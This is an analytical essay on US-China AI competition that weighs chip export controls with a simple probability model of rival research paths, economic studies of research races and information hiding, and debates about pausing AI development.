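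To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, track where they work, place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations and reward whistleblowers. MIRI's researchers think this is feasible because few people can do the banned work. Leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The draft also draws on a 1994 programme that paid Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful research. A similar programme could address the worry about where displaced AI researchers would go by giving them other work.

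Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate people who "play with toy models" and publish the results that discussing such regulation is a waste of time. He would rather persuade researchers to keep their most important ideas to themselves. Much of the relevant work may take place outside the leading AI companies, in university departments and neuroscience laboratories, where it can look like research on memory or brain disease. China would also have to restrain its own state institutes for brain-inspired AI.

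A ban could slow the work even if it didn't stop everyone. Most researchers want a legal job, a salary and publications, so MIRI's researchers suggest that governments start by restricting funding and publishing. Timing is a bigger difficulty. The draft would allow governments to restrict brain-inspired AI and similar approaches if those approaches seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Byrnes expects the successful approach to look irrelevant until at most two years before superintelligence, and possibly until the final training run. If he is right, governments would have to ban the research while it still looked harmless, when a ban would be hardest to justify.

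## When does it pay to leave a rival on a flawed path?

A compute restriction changes how a rival divides its effort among research approaches, even if nobody intended that. If the rival has put most of its effort into language models, and those models will never reach general AI, a restriction might lead it to abandon a dead end. A government that believed this could prefer to leave the rival alone, or even sell it the chips to continue that work.

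### A small model of the choice

The model below is an original illustration, and all its probabilities are invented. A rival puts a share *x* of its effort into an alternative route and the remaining 1 − *x* into language models. If it put everything into language models, it would reach general AI within some fixed period with probability *A*. If it put everything into the alternative, the probability would be *B*. When both are small, the chance of success on each route is roughly proportional to the effort spent there, so the rival's total chance is

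*P* = *A*(1 − *x*) + *Bx*

A restriction cuts the rival's productivity by a fraction *c* on language models and *d* on the alternative. It also moves a share *s* of the rival's total effort from the first route to the second. The chance becomes

*P*′ = *A*(1 − *c*)(1 − *x* − *s*) + *B*(1 − *d*)(*x* + *s*)

The restriction backfires if *P*′ is greater than *P*, which happens when

*B*[(1 − *d*)*s* − *dx*] > *A*[*c*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *c*)*s*]

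The left side is the rival's gain on the alternative route, where the newly moved effort helps but the restriction slows the effort already there. The right side is the rival's loss on language models, where some researchers have left and those who remain are less productive.

Suppose the rival starts with a tenth of its effort on the alternative (*x* = 0.1) and moves another tenth to it (*s* = 0.1). The restriction halves the rival's productivity on language models (*c* = 0.5) and cuts its productivity on the alternative by a fifth (*d* = 0.2). The condition becomes 0.06*B* > 0.5*A*, so the restriction backfires only if *B* is more than about 8.3 times *A*.

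If *A* is 0.30 and *B* is 0.60, the alternative is twice as promising, but the restriction still lowers the rival's chance from 0.33 to 0.216. If *A* is only 0.02 and *B* is still 0.60, the restriction raises the chance from 0.078 to 0.104. These figures assume that both probabilities are small, because adding them double-counts the cases in which both routes succeed, and 0.30 and 0.60 are high for that assumption. Correcting for the double-counting changes the first result to a fall from 0.31 to 0.20 and hardly affects the second.

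Other restrictions give very different thresholds, all with *x* = 0.1:

| Restriction | *s* | *c* | *d* | Backfires if *B* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip shortage | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 8.3 × *A* |
| Chip shortage, but little effort moves | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.2 | never backfires |
| Cap on language models only | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 × *A* |
| Cap on language models only, and much effort moves | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.6 × *A* |
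| Leaky chip controls | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 2 × *A* |

In the second row, the rival loses more on its existing alternative research than it gains from the effort that moves there, so the restriction cannot backfire, however good the alternative is. With these numbers, that holds whenever less than 2.5% of the rival's effort moves. This row probably describes China's leading companies best, since four years of chip controls moved few if any of them away from language models. A cap on language models alone has no such margin, because any move helps the rival on the alternative.

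Leaky controls may alarm a rival into diversifying while leaving it most of its chips. This is an argument for either enforcing a restriction properly or not imposing it.

Only effort that switches to another path counts toward *s*. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that a regime limiting the spread of advanced chips encourages states to smuggle them, make their own, or find algorithms that need less compute. Smuggling and domestic production reduce *c*, and so do better algorithms, as long as researchers use them to build language models.

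A policymaker does not know *A*, but in this model only its average matters. Suppose there is a 25% chance that language models are a dead end, with *A* at 0.02, and a 75% chance that *A* is 0.30. If *B* is 0.60 either way, the chip shortage in the first row lowers the rival's average chance from about 0.27 to 0.19. Leaving the rival alone is the better choice only if the policymaker is more than 81% sure that language models are a dead end.

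Even certainty that the rival's path is a dead end would not be enough to justify leaving the rival on it. With *A* at 0.02, the alternative must also have a better than one-in-six chance of success at full effort, and many unproven ideas would fall short of that. The rival's researchers may also depend on language models as assistants, in which case restricting those models also slows work on the alternative, and *d* is larger than it looks.

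### What a rival gains from a dead end

Language models can give a rival military and economic power without becoming general AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition between the United States and China, reports that the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support cyberattacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without help. When the makers of the Firefox browser used it, they fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A government that had such a model first could have used those bugs to break into computers.

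The economic gains depend on having enough chips to train models and run them for customers. Asia Society, an American institution with a research centre on China, points out that Chinese developers can build competitive models but struggle to serve them to users worldwide. After Zhipu released its GLM-4.7 model, demand overwhelmed its servers, and the company cut new registrations for its coding service to 20% of their previous daily level. More American chips would let Chinese companies sell such services abroad and free some of Huawei's chips for export.

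The model can include this side value. Let *G* be the harm to the restricting country if the rival reaches general AI, and *W* the harm from everything else that the rival could do with its full effort on language models. The chip shortage in the first row reduces the rival's productive effort on language models from 0.9 to 0.4. In the case where it backfires, it raises the chance of general AI by 0.026. The restriction is still worthwhile if

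0.5*W* > 0.026*G*

or if *W* is more than about a twentieth of *G*. A government need not think very highly of language models to believe that. The threshold is much higher for the cap that moves two fifths of the rival's effort. With *A* at 0.02 and *B* at 0.60, that cap raises the rival's chance from 0.078 to 0.305, and *W* would have to be about a third of *G*.

There are reasons to keep *W* modest. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that a better model does not produce military power by itself. Drones also need minerals, factories, engineers and trained units, and a lead on a benchmark may disappear with the next release. Chinese models also benefit people elsewhere, including Americans. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei called openly released models without dangerous capabilities a public good, because businesses and researchers pay only to run them.

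### A flaw that both sides share

American companies are also mostly building language models, with far more money. If *A* is low because language models cannot reach general AI, it is low for American companies as well, and their larger investment is the bigger mistake. A government therefore can't reasonably welcome a rival's investment in language models as a waste while treating its own lead in the same technology as decisive.

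The restrictor also has more control over its own mistake than over the rival's. Suppose it starts with the same split as the rival, and *A* is 0.02 and *B* is 0.60. Moving a tenth of its total effort to the alternative would raise its chance of reaching general AI from 0.078 to 0.136, a gain of 0.058, which is more than twice what the rival gained when the restriction backfired.

A path can also be flawed for only one side. Training language models may work for a country with millions of chips but fail for one with a sixteenth as many, in which case *A* differs between them. The country imposing the restriction would then hope that its rival kept building language models with too few chips instead of looking for a method that suited its position. This is a reason to keep the restriction, since lifting it would remove the flaw, and to watch for signs that the rival is changing methods.

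Chinese labs' progress also depends partly on American labs' progress. ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream. Besides copying outputs and methods, they can buy training data and RL environments for much less a few months after the first customers. If the United States slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to follow. ChinaTalk expects limits on American labs' compute to shrink the American lead but not eliminate it. The leader's pace therefore helps determine *A* for the follower, and a restrictor can slow a rival on this path by slowing down itself, without taking any chips away.

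### What delay is worth

The model leaves out timing, although a few years could matter as much as the final outcome. Suppose that progress is proportional to productive effort and that, at the present rate, the rival would reach general AI in four more years with language models or 16 with the alternative. The chip shortage cuts productive effort on language models from 0.9 to 0.4, so that path would take nine years. Productive effort on the alternative rises from 0.10 to 0.16 despite the shortage, so that path would take ten years.

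The restriction therefore delays general AI by five years if language models lead to it, and brings it forward by six years if they don't. The possibility of delay strengthens the case for a restriction only for someone who already thinks the rival's current approach is likely to succeed, or who worries about what else the rival would gain from language models along the way.

Real delays are likely to be much shorter, because the rival can copy methods and find other chips. Even the November 2026 rule on rented chips might add only about six months to the American lead.

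The value of the extra time depends on how the leader uses it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thinks that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers, but that researchers can learn a great deal from current ones. This benefit requires American labs to slow down as well. According to Bauschard, Amodei believes they can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. Any part of the lead used for safety work is then no longer available for staying ahead.

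Others value delay for reasons unrelated to AI safety. *America's chip export controls are working*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, argues that a clear American lead makes China less willing to start a war over Taiwan. If the lead lasted another five or ten years, China might by then have a less aggressive leader, an older population less inclined to go to war, and a stronger India to contend with. On this view, the controls help even if AI never proves transformative, as long as Chinese leaders think it might.

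### Deny chips because scaling decides the race

The main American arguments about chip sales depend on assumptions about these quantities, although their supporters seldom put them in these terms. Those who want to deny China chips assume that *A* is high, that a chip shortage makes *c* large, and that little effort will move. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor within American control that could let China close the gap.

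This argument is serious because a decision about one product could have a large effect. Noahpinion quotes an estimate by the Institute for Progress that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 would shrink that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year and both sides have equally good methods, the first range corresponds to a lead of about 13 to 17 months and the second to a lead of about one to eight months. These figures ignore older chips, and the sales that Washington later allowed came with restrictions.

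American buyers also want the same chips. Smith and Burack (2025), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, note in *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* that Nvidia's chief executive said everything was "sold out", so factory capacity used for Chinese orders would be unavailable for American and allied ones. They also quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said that money had never been his company's problem but bans on advanced chips were.

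In response to the worry about redirection, Anthropic argues that better algorithms multiply the value of compute but cannot replace it, and that an advantage in chips leads to an advantage in methods, because finding better methods takes experiments that need compute. Anthropic expects that closing the remaining loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It competes with Chinese labs, so it would benefit commercially from this policy, but its argument about experiments is consistent with much of the independent evidence.

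Part of the paper has held up poorly, however. In May 2026 it attributed most past gains in AI capabilities to using more compute. By December one of Anthropic's co-founders was crediting better algorithms with much of the recent improvement, though the company had plenty of chips to find them with. The case for denial would be much weaker if a Chinese lab with few chips reached the frontier using a method it had found itself and American labs could not quickly adopt.

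Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) raises a more common but weaker objection, that hardware controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Many supporters of denial don't expect them to. Smith and Burack describe the controls as a way to prolong an American advantage through a critical period, which the controls could do even if China eventually caught up.

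### Loosen the controls if superintelligence is not near

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman wrote in January 2026 that the right policy depends largely on whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or reach a long plateau. If it accelerates, they want the United States to tighten controls on every part of the chip supply chain as far as it can enforce them. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) accepts this framing and treats a plateau as more likely.

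The core of the argument is sensible. A short delay is extremely valuable if the first country to build superintelligence gains a permanent advantage. Otherwise, the same delay yields a temporary commercial lead, while American suppliers lose the high end of the world's biggest chip market to Chinese suppliers. Brookings adds that leading language models had become hard to tell apart in practice, and that Zhipu had built GLM-5, an open model good at coding, entirely on Chinese chips. In the model's terms, *A* is low and the side value of a few months' lead is small.

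Brookings wrote in February that scaling seemed to have "hit a wall". That premise failed within months, when OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply and AI settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The conditional claim could still be right, since scaling may plateau later, but it did not support loosening controls in 2026.

The argument has another problem, which would remain even if progress stopped. Brookings expected future gains to come from useful applications such as coding tools and legal services, which need large numbers of chips to serve customers. The H200 was well suited to that work. Asia Society argues that Chinese companies can compete abroad without the newest chips if they have enough decent ones to keep their services fast and cheap. If the value lies in applications, selling the H200 helps China compete for it.

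Zhipu is also a less reassuring example than it seemed, since the November rule on rented chips may delay its next flagship model by months. Evidence that Chinese labs were training frontier models on domestic chips, on time and in large numbers, would greatly strengthen the case for loosening restrictions, because denying them chips would then cost American companies sales without slowing anyone down.

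### Sell chips to keep China dependent

Some supporters of chip sales accept that AI is strategically important but want China to keep relying on American technology. Most AI developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and switching to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting much of it. While Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's products, Huawei earns less from its own chips and gets less help improving them. Washington also keeps the ability to cut off supplies later, when a cutoff might matter more.

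Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials seem to have reasoned this way in 2025. They concluded that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips could slow China's drive for independence without giving up the American lead. The H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express.

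Even if selling chips makes a rival fully dependent on them, the benefits come late. Suppose that denying chips halves a rival's productivity for five years, and that domestic chips then reduce the loss to a tenth. Over ten years, the rival loses the equivalent of three years' work. If the United States instead sells chips freely for five years and then cuts them off, a fully dependent rival loses half its productivity for the second five years, or two and a half years' work. Selling is better only if the second five years matter more than the first, which is an odd assumption for anyone who expects general AI soon.

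Beijing has also declined to become dependent on foreign technology. Smith and Burack report that Xi Jinping told officials and industry in 2020 to replace it with domestic supplies. Noahpinion quotes the cybersecurity expert Dmitri Alperovitch predicting that China would train models on Nvidia's chips while it could, while also investing in its own, and drop Nvidia once the Chinese chips were good enough.

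The H200's first year supports him, and may even understate Beijing's resistance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. But according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, Beijing held back the 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong to reduce its dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies needed more compute. Selling American chips cannot keep Chinese companies dependent on them if Beijing can refuse delivery.

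Chinese companies might have been happy to depend on Nvidia. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge", and who did not think imports would slow self-sufficiency. Domestic production is also expensive. According to Asia Society, SMIC's most advanced process costs an estimated 40 to 50% more than the equivalent at Taiwan's TSMC, and its yield of working chips is reportedly about a third of TSMC's. The case for keeping China dependent on American chips would look stronger if Beijing let the stored H200s in and Huawei's orders fell as a result. So far, Chinese companies have tended to buy from both Nvidia and Huawei.

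### Keep the controls as leverage for a joint pause

In a survey of American views on AI exports, Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a "strategy of leverage", which means trading access to American technology for concessions. Some of its supporters want international safety standards. China has little reason to agree to a joint pause if it expects to win the race, but it might agree if chip controls meant it was likely to lose. A government that hopes for such an agreement should therefore keep the controls until it can trade them for one.

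This bet requires only that Chinese leaders want the chips badly enough to give something up for them, regardless of whether language models are the right path. Anthropic thinks talks on safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead, and Amodei's plan for slowing AI development ends with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged the American and Chinese governments to discuss the pace of AI development in a dialogue planned for September 2026, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side.

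Leverage works only if the other side believes that cooperation would bring relief. Sullivan told The Wire China (2025) that strong controls on chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". If that is American policy, the controls may slow China down, but the US can't use them to persuade China to agree to anything. A government has to choose, at least for each type of chip or tool, between withholding it and offering it in negotiations.

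American officials have used chips in negotiations before, but in trade talks. Rhodium Group, a research firm, notes that the Trump administration presented the return of H20 sales in 2025 as a bargaining tool. Rhodium also saw the reversal as an implicit admission that China had effective leverage of its own. If Beijing can win concessions on chips by threatening to cut off other supplies, it has less need to offer a pause in exchange for those concessions.

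The reaction to Amodei's essay suggests how hard a deal would be. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay called for slower development and asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and crack down on smuggling and overseas data centres. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that China's state-backed *Global Times* concluded the real aim was to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from the rules that govern it. President Trump rejected a slowdown the same weekend, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Neither reaction rules out a later agreement, but Chinese officials had little reason to believe restraint would get them chips.

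More pressure may also reduce the trust that a pause needs. Each side would have to believe that the other was not training models in secret, and Beijing has learned from the chip controls to expect the worst of American intentions. Supporters of leverage reply that most of this damage was done in 2022 and that easing the controls now would not undo it. That seems too pessimistic, since governments that withdraw hostile measures usually regain some, but not all, of the trust they lost.

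Pressure could provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought American companies were close to general AI. A large American lead would suggest to them that they had little time left to act. This risk grows with *A*, because a country has more to fear from waiting when it expects its rival to succeed soon.

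The H200s in Hong Kong also weaken the case for leverage, because permission to buy chips that Beijing keeps out is worth little in a negotiation. Newer chips, high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking tools would probably be worth more, since China cannot yet make enough of its own, but American officials are least willing to sell those. The clearest evidence for the leverage bet would be a Chinese offer to accept inspections or limits on training in exchange for a specific easing of the controls.

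A pause might not need China's agreement. ChinaTalk's view that Chinese labs would slow down when American ones did strengthens the case for the United States to pause alone. The controls would then still help protect the American lead, and the United States would not have to bargain them away.

### Diversify one's own research

William Hannas, the lead analyst of CSET's studies of Chinese AI, draws a different lesson from China's interest in several routes. He told Newsweek, in remarks CSET reproduces, that spending billions more on data centres would not be enough and that "competing approaches are needed".

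Diversifying is attractive because it does not require predicting how a rival will respond. If language models are a dead end, the United States would have the people, ideas and chips to pursue the next approach and scale it up. Diversifying is also compatible with any policy on chip sales. A government could deny chips because it thinks *A* is probably high, and fund alternatives in case it is wrong.

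Moving effort to the alternative can also lower the country's chance of reaching general AI. Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that language models are the better route, with *A* at 0.30 and *B* at 0.10. Moving a tenth of the country's effort to the alternative would then lower its chance by 0.02. In the remaining one-in-four case, where the alternative is much better, with *A* at 0.02 and *B* at 0.60, the same move would raise the chance by 0.058. Weighted by these odds, the expected gain and loss almost cancel.

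This calculation probably undervalues the first small investments in a neglected idea, because returns usually diminish as a field becomes crowded. But several well-funded companies are already working on alternatives, so public money would add most where investors see no prospect of a product. Hannas's case would weaken considerably if developers added the missing abilities to language models, as they did with RL. It would also weaken for anyone who shares Byrnes's fear of brain-like AI, because a country that finds a more dangerous route first is still exposed to the danger, and its rivals may soon copy what it found.

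## What do rivals learn from each other's choice of path?

Leaving a rival on a flawed path helps only until the rival notices the flaw. The rival may find it in its own experiments, see other researchers abandon the path, or hear that somebody has succeeded another way. Economists have studied the same problem in research races between companies, and their results depend largely on how much each company can see of the other's work.

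### Hiding a dead end

*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2016) shows why a company might want its competitor to keep working on a dead end. In the model, two firms start on a risky line of research that leads to either a large prize or nothing. There is also a safe line, with a smaller prize that is certain to exist. The first firm to succeed on either line takes that line's prize. Successes become public, for instance through patents, but a firm that reaches a dead end can keep it secret, and neither firm can see which line the other is working on.

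A firm that discovers a research line is a dead end switches to the safe line without revealing what it found. Its competitor keeps searching the dead end, so the first firm pursues the safe prize alone. Without a safe prize, the firm would gain nothing from keeping the secret.

But silence also gives something away. Each firm knows that its competitor would announce a success and conceal a dead end, so the longer it hears nothing, the more it suspects a dead end. Let μ₀ be the initial chance that the risky line is good, and λ the rate at which the competitor makes discoveries. After a time *t* without news, a firm that has found nothing itself should put the chance at

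μ(*t*) = μ₀ / [1 + (1 − μ₀)λ*t*]

An earlier version of the paper, Akcigit and Liu (2013), applies the model to the drug industry. A risky drug is worth $1.4 billion but has only a 17% chance of existing, and the stronger firm makes discoveries at a rate of 6.5% a month. After 36 months without news, the weaker firm puts the chance that the drug exists at about 6% and switches to the safe line, although its own research hasn't shown that the risky line is a dead end. If the stronger firm succeeds on the safe line before then, the weaker firm immediately learns that the risky line is a dead end, because the stronger firm would have left it that early only after discovering this.

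| | Firms hide dead ends | Firms share everything |
|---|---|---|
| Research time per successful risky drug | 14.9 years | 11 years |
| Research cost per successful risky drug | $499 million | $382 million |
| Average time the weaker firm wastes on known dead ends | 9.6 months | none |
| Average time the stronger firm wastes on known dead ends | 11.4 months | none |

Even a safe prize worth $1 more than the cost of the research would give firms a reason to hide their failures. In the example, this destroys 12% of the value the two firms could have created together.

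An AI lab with strong evidence that language models could never become general AI would have a similar motive to keep quiet. It might keep the secret longer than a drug company could, because language models could keep improving every few months even if they were a dead end. Competitors would see regular progress and have less reason to be suspicious. But the lab would also have to hide its move to another approach.

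### Learning from a rival's experiments

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) models a game without secrecy, in which players see everything the others try and what comes of it. Each player divides their effort between a safe option with a known return and a risky option that is either good for all of them or bad for all of them. One success proves that the risky option is good, and it doesn't stop the others from succeeding too. Health authorities testing a new drug are in roughly this position, since each can learn from patients treated elsewhere.

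The players experiment too little, because each would rather let the others pay for the information. Let *s* be the return on the safe option, *g* the average return on a good risky option, and ρ the players' discount rate divided by the rate of successes. Keller and colleagues show that *N* players who acted as a team would keep experimenting until the chance that the risky option is good fell to

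*p* = ρ*s* / [(ρ + *N*)(*g* − *s*) + ρ*s*]

Suppose that a good risky option yields twice as much as the safe one and that ρ is 1. A single player gives up on the risky option when the chance that it is good falls to a third. A team of two gives up at a quarter, and a team of ten at a twelfth. But ten players who act separately and all follow the same strategy give up at a third, as a single player would.

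When a Chinese institute publishes research on an alternative route to general AI, such as brain-inspired learning, American labs can learn from it, and they have more chips to scale up what works. A restriction that pushed a rival towards a better route would therefore do less harm if the rival published its work, and more if it stopped publishing once the results became valuable.

*Rivals' Search for Buried Treasure* (Chatterjee and Evans, 2004) adds competition for a single prize. Two firms choose between two projects, only one of which is right, and each can see which project the other has chosen in the past. A failed search on one project makes the other look better to both firms. For example, suppose that project A has a 60% chance of being right and that, if it is, a firm has a 50% chance of finding this out in a year's work. If one firm spends a year on A without success, the chance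 that A is right falls to 43%, and project B becomes the better bet. If both firms spend a year on A without success, it falls to 27%.

When the projects differ only in their chance of being right, the firms divide their efforts as efficiently as a single owner would. If the projects also differ in cost, the firms may duplicate each other's work too much or too little. Costs do differ in AI, since chip controls make language models more expensive to develop in China than in the United States. The two routes may also both succeed or both fail, so trouble with language models is weaker evidence for the alternatives than it would be if exactly one route could work.

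A firm's visible failures can also mislead its rivals. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) studies a patent race in which a weaker firm may keep trying an unpromising method partly because its lack of success discourages a stronger competitor that would be better at it. A small lab's failure with world models might likewise discourage a larger lab that has the data and chips to make them work.

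### When a rival gives up

A firm that abandons a line of research reveals its doubts to its rivals. Awaya and Krishna (2021), in *Startups and Upstarts*, show that this can make better information a disadvantage. In their model, an established firm and a start-up race to produce an innovation that may not be feasible. They have the same costs and abilities, but the established firm has better information about feasibility. Each can see when the other quits, and neither can rejoin after quitting.

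Suppose that an innovation has a 50% chance of being feasible, that the established firm's information is right 80% of the time and the start-up's 60%, and that research is worth its cost while the chance of feasibility is above 22%. If the established firm has bad news, it puts the chance at 20% and leaves at once. A start-up with good news sees it leave, combines the two pieces of information, and puts the chance at 27%. The start-up therefore stays, as the only firm still doing the research. In every other case the firms leave together and have equal chances of winning, so the start-up wins more often than the established firm.

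The established firm could stay to find out what the start-up knows, but it would have to pay for research in the meantime, and the start-up's information is too poor to be worth the wait. Awaya and Krishna also examine a version in which neither firm can see the other quit. The start-up then cannot learn from the established firm's exit, and the established firm, which is better informed, does better. The start-up's advantage also depends on having some information of its own. If its signal were uninformative, it would quit as soon as it saw the established firm quit.

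That kind of imitation can lead every competitor to abandon a field. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) describes firms that stay in a race partly because their competitor is still in it and so seems optimistic. When one leaves, the other realises that it was too hopeful and may leave immediately. The paper mentions the "fifth-generation" computer programmes of the 1980s, in which Japan, the United States, Britain and Europe all tried to build computers that ran many calculations in parallel. All four gave up by the early 1990s because the few machines they produced did not sell. Highly parallel chips later became the basis of modern AI, so a simultaneous retreat is poor evidence that an idea will never work.

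A retreat can also attract newcomers. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) give the example of Didier Queloz, who began a doctorate in 1992 after astronomers had spent a decade looking for planets around other stars and found none. Those failures made success look less likely but also drove away many competitors. Queloz joined the search and helped make a historic discovery.

American labs run the largest experiments on language models, so they will probably be the first to know if the approach stops working. If they then moved most of their compute to another approach, Chinese labs would learn the result without running the experiments themselves. For a government, leaving a rival on a flawed path therefore conflicts with openly funding alternatives at home, because the funding gives the rival a reason to doubt its own path. Small investments reveal little, because American companies already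 back several approaches, but a large and sudden shift would be hard to miss.

### What a restriction reveals

Chip restrictions make language models harder for a rival to build, but they can also make them more attractive by raising the rival's estimate that they will lead to general AI. Suppose a Chinese lab thinks there is a 40% chance that they will. It also believes that American officials know more than it does, and that they are 80% likely to restrict chips if language models do lead to general AI and 40% likely if they don't. When the restriction arrives, the lab should raise its estimate to 57%.

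The signal is much weaker if officials have other reasons to restrict chips, such as military uses or trade disputes. If there is a 70% chance that they would have restricted them even if language models led nowhere, the estimate rises only to 43%. The recipient may also suspect a bluff, as Zhu Songchun seems to when he complains about the American "narrative" on chips. Still, the signal usually discourages redirection, and it may be one reason Chinese companies responded to the controls by looking for more chips, though a simpler reason is that language models were already selling.

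Relaxing a restriction also sends a signal. A government that sold chips in the hope that a rival would waste them could not say so publicly, but in a democracy it would still have to justify the sales. American commentators have already argued publicly that chip sales are less risky if language models are about to plateau, and Chinese officials can read those arguments.

Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and senior Chinese scientists have all publicly described the possible flaw in language models. One side could still hide decisive evidence that the critics are right, or an alternative that works.

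### How ideas travel between AI labs

Neither would be easy to hide for long. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute keep up, and describes several ways ideas reach them. Researchers gossip, move to other companies and reconstruct methods from whatever is public. Sometimes it is enough to know that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has achieved a breakthrough, others know that the effort is worthwhile.

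Developers can quickly reproduce a result once a rival has shown it is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained one of these, R1, with 4 × 10^24 operations and guesses that o1 took about ten times as many. Chinese researchers may be especially quick to respond to such news if Yao Shunyu is right that they prefer problems others have shown to be solvable.

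Copying still takes time and compute. A lab that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved further ahead. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently cannot rely on copying alone. Leading labs also learn from others by reading the academic literature, studying open models and hiring from smaller labs. For these reasons, Epoch AI doubts that the spread of ideas can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

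However, a government that hopes its rival will keep pursuing the wrong approach can no longer count on this once the rival learns that another approach works, even if the rival hasn't fully caught up. o1 and AlphaFold 2 suggest that rivals would learn this within months of a public success, though both could run on familiar hardware and used familiar kinds of neural network. A robot that learned in an entirely new way might take longer to copy. If the inventor kept it inside the company, outsiders might see only a change in hiring or an unexplained improvement in products.

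Distillation may instead keep a follower on the leader's path. About four billion tokens of DeepSeek-R1's output are enough to pass on much of its reasoning ability to a smaller model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cuts a follower's compute needs several-fold. Only a lab whose models can learn from a language model's text gets this saving, so a lab that switched to world models would lose much of it. Blocking distillation therefore makes a rival's language models worse, but also gives the rival one less reason to keep building them.

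### Byrnes's silence

Steven Byrnes has to decide as an individual how much to tell people he thinks are on the wrong path. If someone is racing to build superintelligence without worrying about the danger, Byrnes would rather not talk them out of the wrong path. He also avoids arguing with researchers who are trying to make language models safe, because there are few of them and he might be wrong.

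Byrnes keeps his detailed reasons private because they might help someone build dangerous AI sooner. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he adds that if his ideas are wrong, nobody loses much by not hearing them. He thinks the harms of sharing them would mostly outweigh the benefits. He urges other researchers to keep important ideas to themselves and asks their managers not to base pay and promotion on publications. He points out that companies in other industries, such as SpaceX, publish far less than AI companies do. He expects such requests to delay dangerous AI only slightly.

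If he is wrong, his silence does more harm than this argument implies. His public warning about a pause rests on his view of language models, and policymakers cannot check his reasons for that view. Commenters on his post asked how long he had held the view and how well it had predicted GPT-4. He answered that he wasn't trying to persuade anyone and had almost no record as a forecaster. Another commenter agreed with him about language models and also preferred not to explain why. Such a discussion can make a view look better supported without giving anyone a new reason to believe it.

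Byrnes has since explained part of his thinking when people pressed him. He has a stronger case for withholding a design for a better algorithm than for withholding evidence that language models will fail, although the evidence might hint at the design. If he showed both to a few trusted reviewers, governments could learn whether the argument is sound without it being made public. His silence can do little to keep developers mistaken about language models while better-known critics make similar arguments in public.

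### Graphite and heavy water

Germany's wartime reactor programme is a rare case in which one side hid a promising path and attacked the supplies for another, and its rival did not change paths. A reactor works when the neutrons released by one splitting uranium atom split others. Slow neutrons do this best, so the uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. *An Early History of Heavy Water* lists heavy water, very pure graphite and beryllium as the only three practical moderators for natural uranium. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, is the best of them but was scarce. Graphite was much easier to obtain, but tiny amounts of boron in it can absorb enough neutrons to prevent a chain reaction.

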